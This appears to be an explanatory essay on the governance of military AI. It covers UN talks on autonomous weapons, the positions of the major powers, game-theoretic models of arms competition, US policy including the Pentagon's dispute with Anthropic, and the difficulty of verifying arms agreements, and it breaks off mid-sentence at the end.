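# Strategic Competition and the Limits of Military AI Governance: Weak Agreements and Issue Linkage

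## What is military AI governance, and who negotiates it?

Military AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and national policies by which governments try to control how armed forces use artificial intelligence. These uses include targeting, intelligence, planning, logistics, cyber operations and weapons. Most of the diplomacy has dealt with autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons.

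Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to suspend testing and deployment until they had discussed the matter fully. States preferred to hold these discussions among arms control diplomats rather than in human rights bodies, as Creutz recounts in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026). Since 2014 they have held most of them in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

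### Autonomous weapons and the rest of military AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most military AI, including some of the more worrying kinds, such as targeting support. Israel has used an AI-assisted system, Lavender, to identify and track suspected members of Hamas. Such software falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if it only proposes a target and a person orders the strike, even if that person spends only seconds on the decision.

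The Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that allegedly hunted and killed fighters of the Libyan National Army in 2020, comes closer to the definition. It is unclear whether it did so without human approval, and Creutz notes that neither governments nor manufacturers seem willing to say whether cases like these involved full autonomy.

Nuclear early-warning software searches satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch and alerts the officers on duty. A rule about weapons that select their own targets would not cover this software because it fires nothing, but a false alarm could mislead a leader who has only minutes to decide. Autonomy does not always require AI. For example, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for launching a nuclear attack, on predefined rules.

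Diplomats often describe the human role by its relation to a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each use of lethal force. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene. A human out of the loop cannot stop the weapon after activating it.

Negotiators have spent years debating which weapons the definition should cover. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes two of the disputes. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared that it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the definition. Each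 word helps decide whose weapons a future rule would cover. In September 2026 the negotiators agreed on a general description of the weapons, which Italy's delegate called broad enough to refine later.

Governments have so far said less about military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues point out that 73 states sent the UN secretary-general their views on autonomous weapons in 2024, but only 31 member states sent views on other military AI in 2025.

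### What a state can promise

The strictest promise is a prohibition, which bans a weapon or practice. CCW members adopted one for lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons came into use. A restriction on use leaves the weapon legal but limits where or how forces may use it, as the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons does for attacks near civilians. A numerical limit sets a ceiling, as the 2010 New START treaty did for American and Russian nuclear warheads. Negotiators rarely discuss numerical limits for autonomous weapons because they are arguing about what a machine may do.

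A rule of behaviour governs how forces act, whatever equipment they have. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed one in 2025 when he urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. Confidence-building measures are less demanding. They reduce the risk of misunderstanding through hotlines, notifications or exchanges of information, without limiting forces. Statements of principle are the least demanding. In 2019 CCW members endorsed eleven principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

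A commitment is legally binding if states have agreed to create a legal obligation and formally consented to it; how strict it sounds matters little. For a treaty, this normally means that negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each state ratifies it under its own constitution. Once the treaty is in force, a state that breaks it is legally responsible to the other parties. States that do not join have no obligations under it. No international police force exists to compel compliance, so a binding rule may go unenforced, but breaking it has more serious consequences than abandoning a declaration, where the only penalty is political embarrassment.

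The wording of an agreement often shows whether it is meant to be binding. Treaties tend to use "shall", but in its draft of December 2025, the CCW GGE (2025), the expert group that handles autonomous weapons, wrote that states "should" review whether a new weapon would break international law. In the same passage, the group encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrecy. A government could accept this text and change very little.

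Whatever the talks produce, international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions before attacking. All parties to the talks accept that this law covers autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what it requires. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that it already requires human control and judgment, if only implicitly. The United States regards control and judgment as useful ways of complying with the law, but not as existing legal requirements. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, it has also consistently opposed any fixed threshold of human control. A treaty requiring human control and judgment would therefore largely restate existing obligations on Austria's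 reading of the law, but impose new ones on the American reading.

### Where states negotiate

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon or its remnants. A sixth protocol could regulate autonomous weapons and would bind the parties that accepted it. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any CCW member may attend, has done the preparatory work. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The word "instrument" is deliberately vague and can mean a treaty or a political declaration.

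Both the GGE and the full membership work by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. The GGE can only make recommendations, so an unwilling government can object twice, first when the experts write their report and again when the members decide what to do with it. The experts agreed on a report in September 2026. In November, at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, the members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open, as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

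Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and resolutions pass by majority, so no single government can block one. The resolutions do not oblige states to give up or restrict any weapon, but the Assembly can commission reports, convene meetings and start a treaty negotiation. Austria has led its resolutions on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored a separate series on the rest of military AI, which led to a plan for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The Assembly can also take up matters that fit poorly in the CCW, which focuses on the law of war. For example, at consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, governments discussed police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups.

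Other texts are opt-in. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in 2023, 2024 and February 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding text that governments could choose to endorse. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. Under the declaration, endorsing states should review the legality of their systems, train the people who use them, test them properly, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is broader than the CCW's work because it covers all military AI, not only weapons. It creates no legal duties, and Creutz reads it as a sign that Washington did not want a binding instrument. States can write an opt-in text without bargaining with their rivals, but the rivals can then decline to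 endorse it. Some states complained to Guterres that initiatives outside the UN could split the debate and undermine more inclusive efforts.

Two governments can also negotiate directly, without needing other countries to agree, and can choose a treaty, a joint statement or a private understanding. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

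### What the main states want

In September 2026, a week after the experts finished, diplomats met in Geneva to prepare for the November conference. The table draws mainly on their statements there, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is a machine-generated transcript, not an official record. The Chinese entry also draws on China's earlier papers.

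| State or group | New binding rules? | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies; voluntary exchanges of national practice |
| China | In principle, later | A ban on a narrow class of weapons; national measures for the rest; a next step that all can accept |
| Russia | Opposes | Further discussion, in the CCW only; each state to choose its own form of human control |
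| India | Not seeking them now | More deliberation; exchanges on national practice; no stigma on the technology and no parallel rules elsewhere |
| France, Germany, United Kingdom | France open to negotiating; Germany and the UK left the legal form open | Further work in the CCW on terms that can win consensus (France, UK); a "meaningful instrument" (Germany) |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and allies | Support | Negotiations now, on prohibitions for some systems and regulation of others |

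The American and Russian entries look alike, and a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026 listed both countries among the opponents of new binding instruments. In September, their delegates sounded rather different. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. The American delegate praised the experts' report, listed the questions it had left open, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and suggested subgroups of specialists to work on them. This amounts to a rough work plan, but it sets no date by which anyone would have to accept a limit.

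In September 2025, France and Germany joined 40 other states in declaring themselves ready to negotiate within the CCW, but Britain did not. The states that want a treaty are also divided. Creutz lists many African, Latin American and Caribbean states as favouring a complete ban, while Austria prefers what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the others.

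China accepts two tiers as well, and on paper it wants a ban. The difficulty is what it would ban. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) an "unacceptable" weapon has five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
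- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China proposed considering a ban on weapons with all five characteristics, similar to the blinding-laser protocol. A weapon would fall outside the ban if it had an off switch or could tell one target from another. A weapon that killed regardless of target would already break the law of war, and a competent army seems to have little reason to want one. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) calls China's position "remarkably narrow" and finds it unchanged through the 2025 meetings.

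China's paper does describe its list as open to additions, and it asks for more specific criteria. It also defines "acceptable" weapons quite strictly, as ones that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. A weapon that nobody can recall but that discriminates between targets fits neither the list nor this definition, and much of the argument is about weapons that fall between the two.

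China has long attached conditions to its support for a treaty. In 2018 it backed a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not on their development. On the same day, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), its air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. More recently, China has said that it will support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. Under a consensus rule, China has a say in when those conditions are met.

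### Majority support without a treaty

Many states support binding rules. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98. That count comes from a campaign group, but Løvold, who also favours a treaty, likewise describes a clear majority behind a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Lower figures in circulation measure something different. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts governments that accept the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, which a state can do without wanting those negotiations to produce a treaty.

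The United States and Russia resist this majority, while China and India hedge. These states have some of the most capable armed forces, and they have practical reasons for their positions: an autonomous weapon can keep working when jamming cuts its radio link, it reacts faster than a person, and it may spare soldiers' lives. Austria answered in September that technology leaves no more time for deliberation, and that another round would settle none of the open questions.

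Singapore, which sympathises with the idea of binding rules, told the same meeting that a treaty could hardly be effective if the states that can build and operate these weapons stayed out. Treaty supporters therefore need the major powers' consent, even if a majority of states is on their side. Those powers judge any limit partly by how it would affect their position against one another.

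## Why do major powers fear that restraint would cost them an advantage?

At the REAIM summit in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI because they want responsible restrictions, but not if these hold them back while their adversaries carry on. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), he said Russia and China were "moving very fast", which he thought made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

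The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is a simple model, but it shows how two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint can fail to achieve it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to build a new AI weapon or hold back. In the table, the first number in each cell is the state's own score and the second is its rival's. Higher is better.

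| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one state builds the weapon, it gains a military edge and scores 4, while the state that held back scores 1. If both build it, neither gains an edge, but both pay for it and take on the risk of accidents, so each scores 2. If both hold back, they avoid the cost and the risk, and each scores 3.

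If its rival holds back, a state scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If its rival builds, the state scores 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is therefore better whatever the rival does, which makes it what game theorists call a "dominant" strategy. The rival faces the same choice, so both build and score 2, although both could have scored 3. This happens even if neither government is aggressive. A mutual promise to hold back would not change the result, since each would still score higher by breaking it.

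Real rivals face each other repeatedly, which gives them a way to sustain mutual restraint. Suppose each state holds back as long as the other does, and builds permanently once the other breaks the arrangement. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

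- Restraint brings 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total.
- Cheating brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if *w*, the weight a state gives the next round relative to this one, is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the gap between cheating successfully and ending up in an arms race. A state that meets this threshold will hold back, provided each side can see what the other is building, which is hard with software.

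The scores are invented, so 0.5 doesn't measure anything. The useful part is which way the threshold moves when circumstances change.

### When the rival's gain counts as a loss

So far each state has cared only about its own score. Governments in a lasting rivalry may also mind how well the other side does, because it could use its gains against them. To include these relative gains, subtract *k* times the rival's score from each state's own. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3*k*, mutual building 2 − 2*k*, and building alone 4 − *k*. The threshold becomes:

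*w* ≥ [(4 − *k*) − (3 − 3*k*)] / [(4 − *k*) − (2 − 2*k*)] = (1 + 2*k*)/(2 + *k*)

| Concern about the rival's score (*k*) | Weight on the next round needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 |

When *k* = 1, a state cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. Mutual restraint and an arms race both leave that gap at zero, so the state values them equally, and the threat of an arms race does not deter it from cheating. A state that discounts the future even slightly will cheat.

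The political scientist Joseph Grieco made the relative-gains argument in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), answering scholars who thought repeated dealings could sustain cooperation without a world government. His formula differs slightly from the one above because it multiplies *k* by the gap between the two scores, but the threshold rises in the same way. He expected *k* to be larger between adversaries than between old allies.

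Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the fear of a partner gaining more impedes cooperation most when there are only two states, and that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. If two states out of ten cooperate, both gain on the other eight, and a state that refuses every deal for fear of one partner falls behind the rest. At least six or seven countries have serious military AI programmes, which should reduce this fear, though less so if the United States compares itself mainly with China.

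Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), argued that a state's sensitivity to its rival's gains (*k*) depends on whether the rival could later use those gains to attack successfully, and is not a fixed attitude. If war would be ruinous even for the stronger side, a small edge matters little and states can cooperate on uneven terms.

This seems the most useful of the three arguments for understanding military AI, because it suggests that the answer depends on how the AI is used. Nuclear weapons make war between the major powers ruinous, which should keep *k* low. But an AI system that could find a rival's missile submarines would threaten that deterrent, and *k* would rise sharply.

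The pessimistic result also depends on the scores, which assume that each state would most like to build alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A government might instead prefer that no state had a weapon that could start a war by accident, even if it could be the only owner. If mutual restraint scores 4 and building alone scores 3, with the other scores unchanged, the game becomes a stag hunt. Game theorists took the name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can run off after a hare.

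In a stag hunt, a state will hold back if it is sure its rival will too, and will build only if it expects the rival to build. With these scores, restraint makes sense whenever the chance that the rival will hold back is at least one half. Both governments prefer mutual restraint and lack only confidence in each other, so modest steps such as hotlines and public statements might be enough.

Concern for relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If a state subtracts *k* times its rival's payoff from its own, mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4*k* and building alone is worth 3 − *k*. Once *k* exceeds one third, the state does better by building even if it is certain that its rival will not.

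Governments have treated some military uses of AI differently from others. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, presumably because neither wanted a machine on either side to make them. But on battlefield weapons, Løvold reported that in November 2026 Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the CCW's mandate. A government that wanted mutual restraint and lacked only reassurance would have had little reason to refuse talks, although Russia may also have distrusted where they would lead.

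### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still grow more afraid of each other. In this security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels less secure and arms in response, and the first state takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

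Defensive military AI is hard to distinguish from offensive military AI. Software that steers an interceptor towards an incoming drone can, with some changes, steer an attack drone towards a truck. A rival that photographs the aircraft learns little about what the software would do in a war. Whether AI favours attack is less clear, since cheap drones help whichever side has more of them.

American officials often justify autonomy by pointing to what others might do. They have said that the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a similar point about Pentagon rules, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any discussion has to include "what the adversaries are doing".

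The Pentagon's revised doctrine on choosing targets follows the same logic. Under current rules, people initiate an action. The doctrine describes a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates it under human control, and suggests that the speed of future war and adversaries' success with AI could require fully autonomous systems. This account comes from Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), the Russian state agency's summary of Western reports for Chinese readers. An American precaution against Russia and China was thus reported in both countries as an American plan.

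The threat may be smaller than it looks. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. In President Trump's June 2026 order on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House claims that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no example. Governments also tend to hear about a rival's successful tests and seldom about its failed ones.

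Defence planners reasonably prefer to err on the side of building AI weapons, because overrating a weapon wastes money, while underrating it may lose them a war. This reasoning is weaker for weapons that could cause a war through an accident or a false alarm, since building those too eagerly is also dangerous. Mistaken fears, unlike real conflicts of interest, can shrink when governments learn more about each other, but that is difficult with military AI because satellites cannot photograph a targeting algorithm.

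### What is particular to AI

A government that gave up blinding lasers knew roughly what it was giving up, but nobody knows how valuable military AI will be in ten years. A limit that seems minor now could later rule out something decisive, or years of negotiation could produce a limit on an obsolete weapon. Rounds told NOTUS that a policy in this field can be out of date six months after its adoption. This uncertainty makes waiting attractive, especially because treaties are hard to revise.

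It is also unclear how long a lead would last. If rivals can copy a new system within months, building alone brings little advantage and restraint is easier to sustain. But if a state that cheats stays ahead for *n* rounds before its rival catches up, restraint requires *w*ⁿ ≥ 0.5 in the basic game. The threshold for *w* therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 for a lead of two rounds and 0.79 for three. If AI helps its owner to develop better AI, the lead could compound and the rival might never catch up. No threat of later punishment would then deter cheating, because the state that cheated would never face an equal opponent again.

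No government can be sure whether a lead in military AI would compound. A planner who sees even a modest chance that it would may treat the race as one the country must not lose.

Limits on military AI might also spread to civilian industry. Armies increasingly adapt commercial software, and Trump's order directs the US military to do so. A rule about developing the underlying technology could therefore affect software companies, though a rule about how soldiers may use a weapon would hardly do so. In a working paper for the UN's June talks on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) called restrictions that impede "legitimate innovation" unacceptable and warned against discriminatory export controls. In *High Level Segment on 24 Feb 2026*, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2026) similarly urged against stigmatising technologies that could reduce poverty, while warning that they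 bring "new forms of advantage, vulnerability, and competition".

The size of this risk depends on definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right when it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This makes sense militarily, since the software may matter more than the drone that carries the explosive, but it would bring general-purpose AI models closer to being covered by a weapons treaty. Such fears can stall talks while definitions are still being negotiated. According to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), governments worry that merely accepting a definition could restrict their forces on the battlefield.

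### The state that is ahead and the state catching up

The two states are rarely equals, although the table of scores treats them that way. A state that is ahead expects to do fairly well in an open race. If it would score 2.5 instead of 2 when both states build, the threshold for restraint rises to 1/1.5, or about 0.67, because an arms race is a milder punishment. If it would score more than 3, it prefers the race to mutual restraint and no longer faces a dilemma.

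A state that is behind objects instead that a freeze would leave it behind permanently. If it scores mutual restraint at 2.5 rather than 3, its threshold is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The same agreement can therefore look unacceptable to both states, since the leader fears giving up its lead and the other fears making that lead permanent.

Russia stated the second complaint clearly in its working paper. It argued that the idea of "responsible" military AI serves to consolidate the position of the leading countries, which would write rules that suited them, keep their own freedom of action and hold back development in states they considered "undesirable". Russia also called it premature to discuss bans or restrictions before states agree on basic terms.

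Responsible-use rules could help protect an American lead, since a country with good testing facilities can meet a testing standard more easily than one without. But the United States declined to endorse the REAIM text in 2026. If the rules were mainly a way to protect its lead, Washington apparently no longer valued that protection.

The paper is also inconsistent about reliability. Russia listed reliability among the advantages of military AI and among the ways to keep weapons under human control, but rejected it as too subjective for international discussion. Russia seems to want reliable weapons without letting other countries judge whether they are reliable.

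In its 2019 defence white paper, China's government warned of technological surprise and a growing gap between generations of technology, and judged that its forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Two years later, in a position paper on military AI, it urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage. One would expect such an appeal from a government that feared being left behind, and the restraint it called for would have disadvantaged the leader more than the follower. That fear is also consistent with the narrow ban that China proposed in 2022, which would not have restricted its own programmes.

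India talks less about its rivals than about balancing military and humanitarian concerns. When it voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025, its delegate spoke of weighing "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2025). This wording leaves ample room for weapons that India may want against China or Pakistan.

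Being behind does not always make a state hostile to limits. Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2013. Its neighbor and rival, India, is larger and richer, and a treaty that bound India could be worth more to Pakistan than the weapons it would give up. Russia, by contrast, may believe it can still compete, and its forces are fighting a war in which drones matter a great deal.

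The pattern of support in November 2026 broadly fits the theory. The main advocates of negotiating a binding treaty within a year were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). None of them is in an AI arms race with a major power. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the states that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as reluctant to accept limits on themselves. But this is only a correlation. The seven countries have long traditions of supporting humanitarian law or disarmament, and might have taken the same side anyway.

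### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this does not mean that a person must control each strike. The judgment can come earlier, when someone decides how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

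The directive does place real demands on the military. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. If the weapon cannot stay within its limits of time and area, it must end the engagement or get input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for "urgent military need", though Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

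Since 2025, the Trump administration has put more weight on speed. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened the rules on buying small drones so that units could get them faster. In January 2026, he told the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Trump's stated aim in his order of 5 June was a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, and he blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that had slowed adoption. The order gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year.

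The 90 days ended on 3 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September. No report of a release had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say whether the new one will be looser.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon wants the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 and plans to propose a commander to Trump by 7 January.

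*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said that the US position had hardened in the six months before September and that Washington now favoured something closer to guidelines than a treaty. The United States formally approached at least six countries to seek their support.

The prisoner's dilemma would predict all this, but rivalry is not the only possible cause. The new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making opponents spend more on defence than the Americans spend on drones. An army that had watched the war in Ukraine might want cheap drones even if China had none. The administration also dislikes regulation, at home as well as abroad.

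A more basic objection is that an unreliable weapon harms its owner. A drone that attacks friendly troops, or stops working when the enemy jams it, is no advantage, so an army has selfish reasons to be careful. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusted the military to put reliability first. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) supports his view, since it has guidelines to reduce both the likelihood and the consequences of failures. Trump's order emphasizes speed, but it also requires AI that is reliable and controllable.

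This self-interest is real but limited. A government that fears falling behind may accept a weapon that fails more often and hope to fix it later, and the directive's waiver exists for such emergencies. The weapon's owner also does not suffer from every mistake. Early in its war with Iran, the United States struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. Whether AI caused the error is unclear. But the victims were Iranian children, and an army that worried only about its own losses would have had little reason to prevent it. Horowitz himself wanted Congress to require human judgment over the use of force by law.

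### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government has also resisted limits from one of its suppliers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

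By then Claude had a significant role in US military operations. The military used it to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

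Trump's June order turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. No company may have the ability to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, many observers see the contract rule as a response to Anthropic.

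On the face of it, Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons should have cost the Pentagon little. A defence official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that is so, the company was asking the military not to do something that it was not doing. (The official also attributed this practice to Directive 3000.09, which in fact permits weapons that select and attack targets on their own.)

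The government replies that the harm comes from letting a supplier decide, because a commander cannot stop in the middle of a war to ask for approval and a future president may need a use that nobody expects today. This is a serious argument, and it applies whether or not China is building the same thing. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Washington will not let outsiders limit its options. It is weaker evidence that rivalry is the reason, because a government with no foreign competitor might also object to a private company's veto.

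### Restraint that costs little

Some limits, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, would take almost no advantage away from the major powers, so fear of losing an advantage should not stop those powers from accepting them. Human control of drones may also sacrifice less than armies suggest. Jamming is a common argument for autonomy, but it does not affect the drones that Russian forces in Ukraine have flown on fibre-optic cables. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) notes that operators keep control of these drones and can call off an attack even under heavy electronic warfare. It also reports that Russian crews have used them to hunt civilians, so human control does not guarantee lawful conduct.

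The cable limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs an operator, so cable-controlled drones cannot provide the large swarms or fast reactions that attract armies to autonomy. Human control is a small military disadvantage in some missions and a large one in others, and a general rule requiring it would apply to both.

The Geneva talks of September 2026 are harder to explain by fear of military disadvantage. American and Russian diplomats removed passages requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable, and requiring humans to review targets identified by AI. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported for Xinhua, China's state news agency, that the Pentagon's 2023 directive has several provisions similar to the deleted ones. The United States was refusing to commit internationally to some of what it already required of its own military.

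Trump had ordered a revision of the directive, so American diplomats may have been avoiding commitments that the new version would contradict. But governments also have a more general reason to treat an international text differently from their own rules, which are easier to change. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive in a few months and waive the senior review in an emergency. A treaty would take away much of that freedom, and even a non-binding text could become the first draft of one. The United States would be giving up that freedom in return for promises from Russia and China, and it would want a way to check that they were keeping them.

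## Can promises about military AI be checked?

A government that wants to prove it is keeping a promise can open its factories and bases to inspectors, hand over records and leave its weapons where satellites can photograph them. Yet states rarely agree to inspections thorough enough to catch secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the other military secrets that inspectors would see. If cheating were the only worry, states could agree to thorough inspections and would not need to trust each other.

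### How much a state can afford to show

An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how the guards work and what other weapons are there. Verification, the process of checking whether parties are keeping an agreement, must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather break the deal and use the information to attack or arm more cleverly.

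Transparency can be measured from 0 to 1, where the number is the chance of catching a cheat in any one round. If inspections deter cheating at 0.3 or above and the inspected state can tolerate exposure up to 0.7, any level between the two suits both governments, so a deal is possible. But if inspections deter cheating only at 0.6 or above and exposure becomes dangerous above 0.4, no level suits both. At 0.5, for example, inspections are too weak for one government and too intrusive for the other.

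The repeated prisoner's dilemma might explain the lower figure. The scores are the same as before, and *w* is again the weight a state gives to the next round. If inspectors have a chance *p* of catching a cheat in each round, restraint is worthwhile when *p* is at least (1 − *w*)/*w*. That threshold is about 0.3 for a state with a *w* of 0.77 and 0.6 for a less patient state with a *w* of 0.625.

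In Coe and Vaynman's model, the lower limit on monitoring rises when a state could arm quickly or when the new weapon would matter greatly. For example, a total ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a ceiling of a hundred, because a few secret bombs change more when the permitted number is zero. The upper limit falls when inspecting the weapon could expose other secrets. Military AI appears to meet all three conditions, so promises about it would be hard to check.

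Coe and Vaynman's most vivid case is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing UN inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to places like Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to see that office because it was responsible for concealing weapons work, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior Americans took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime. That seems too strong, since the United States already wanted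 Saddam gone.

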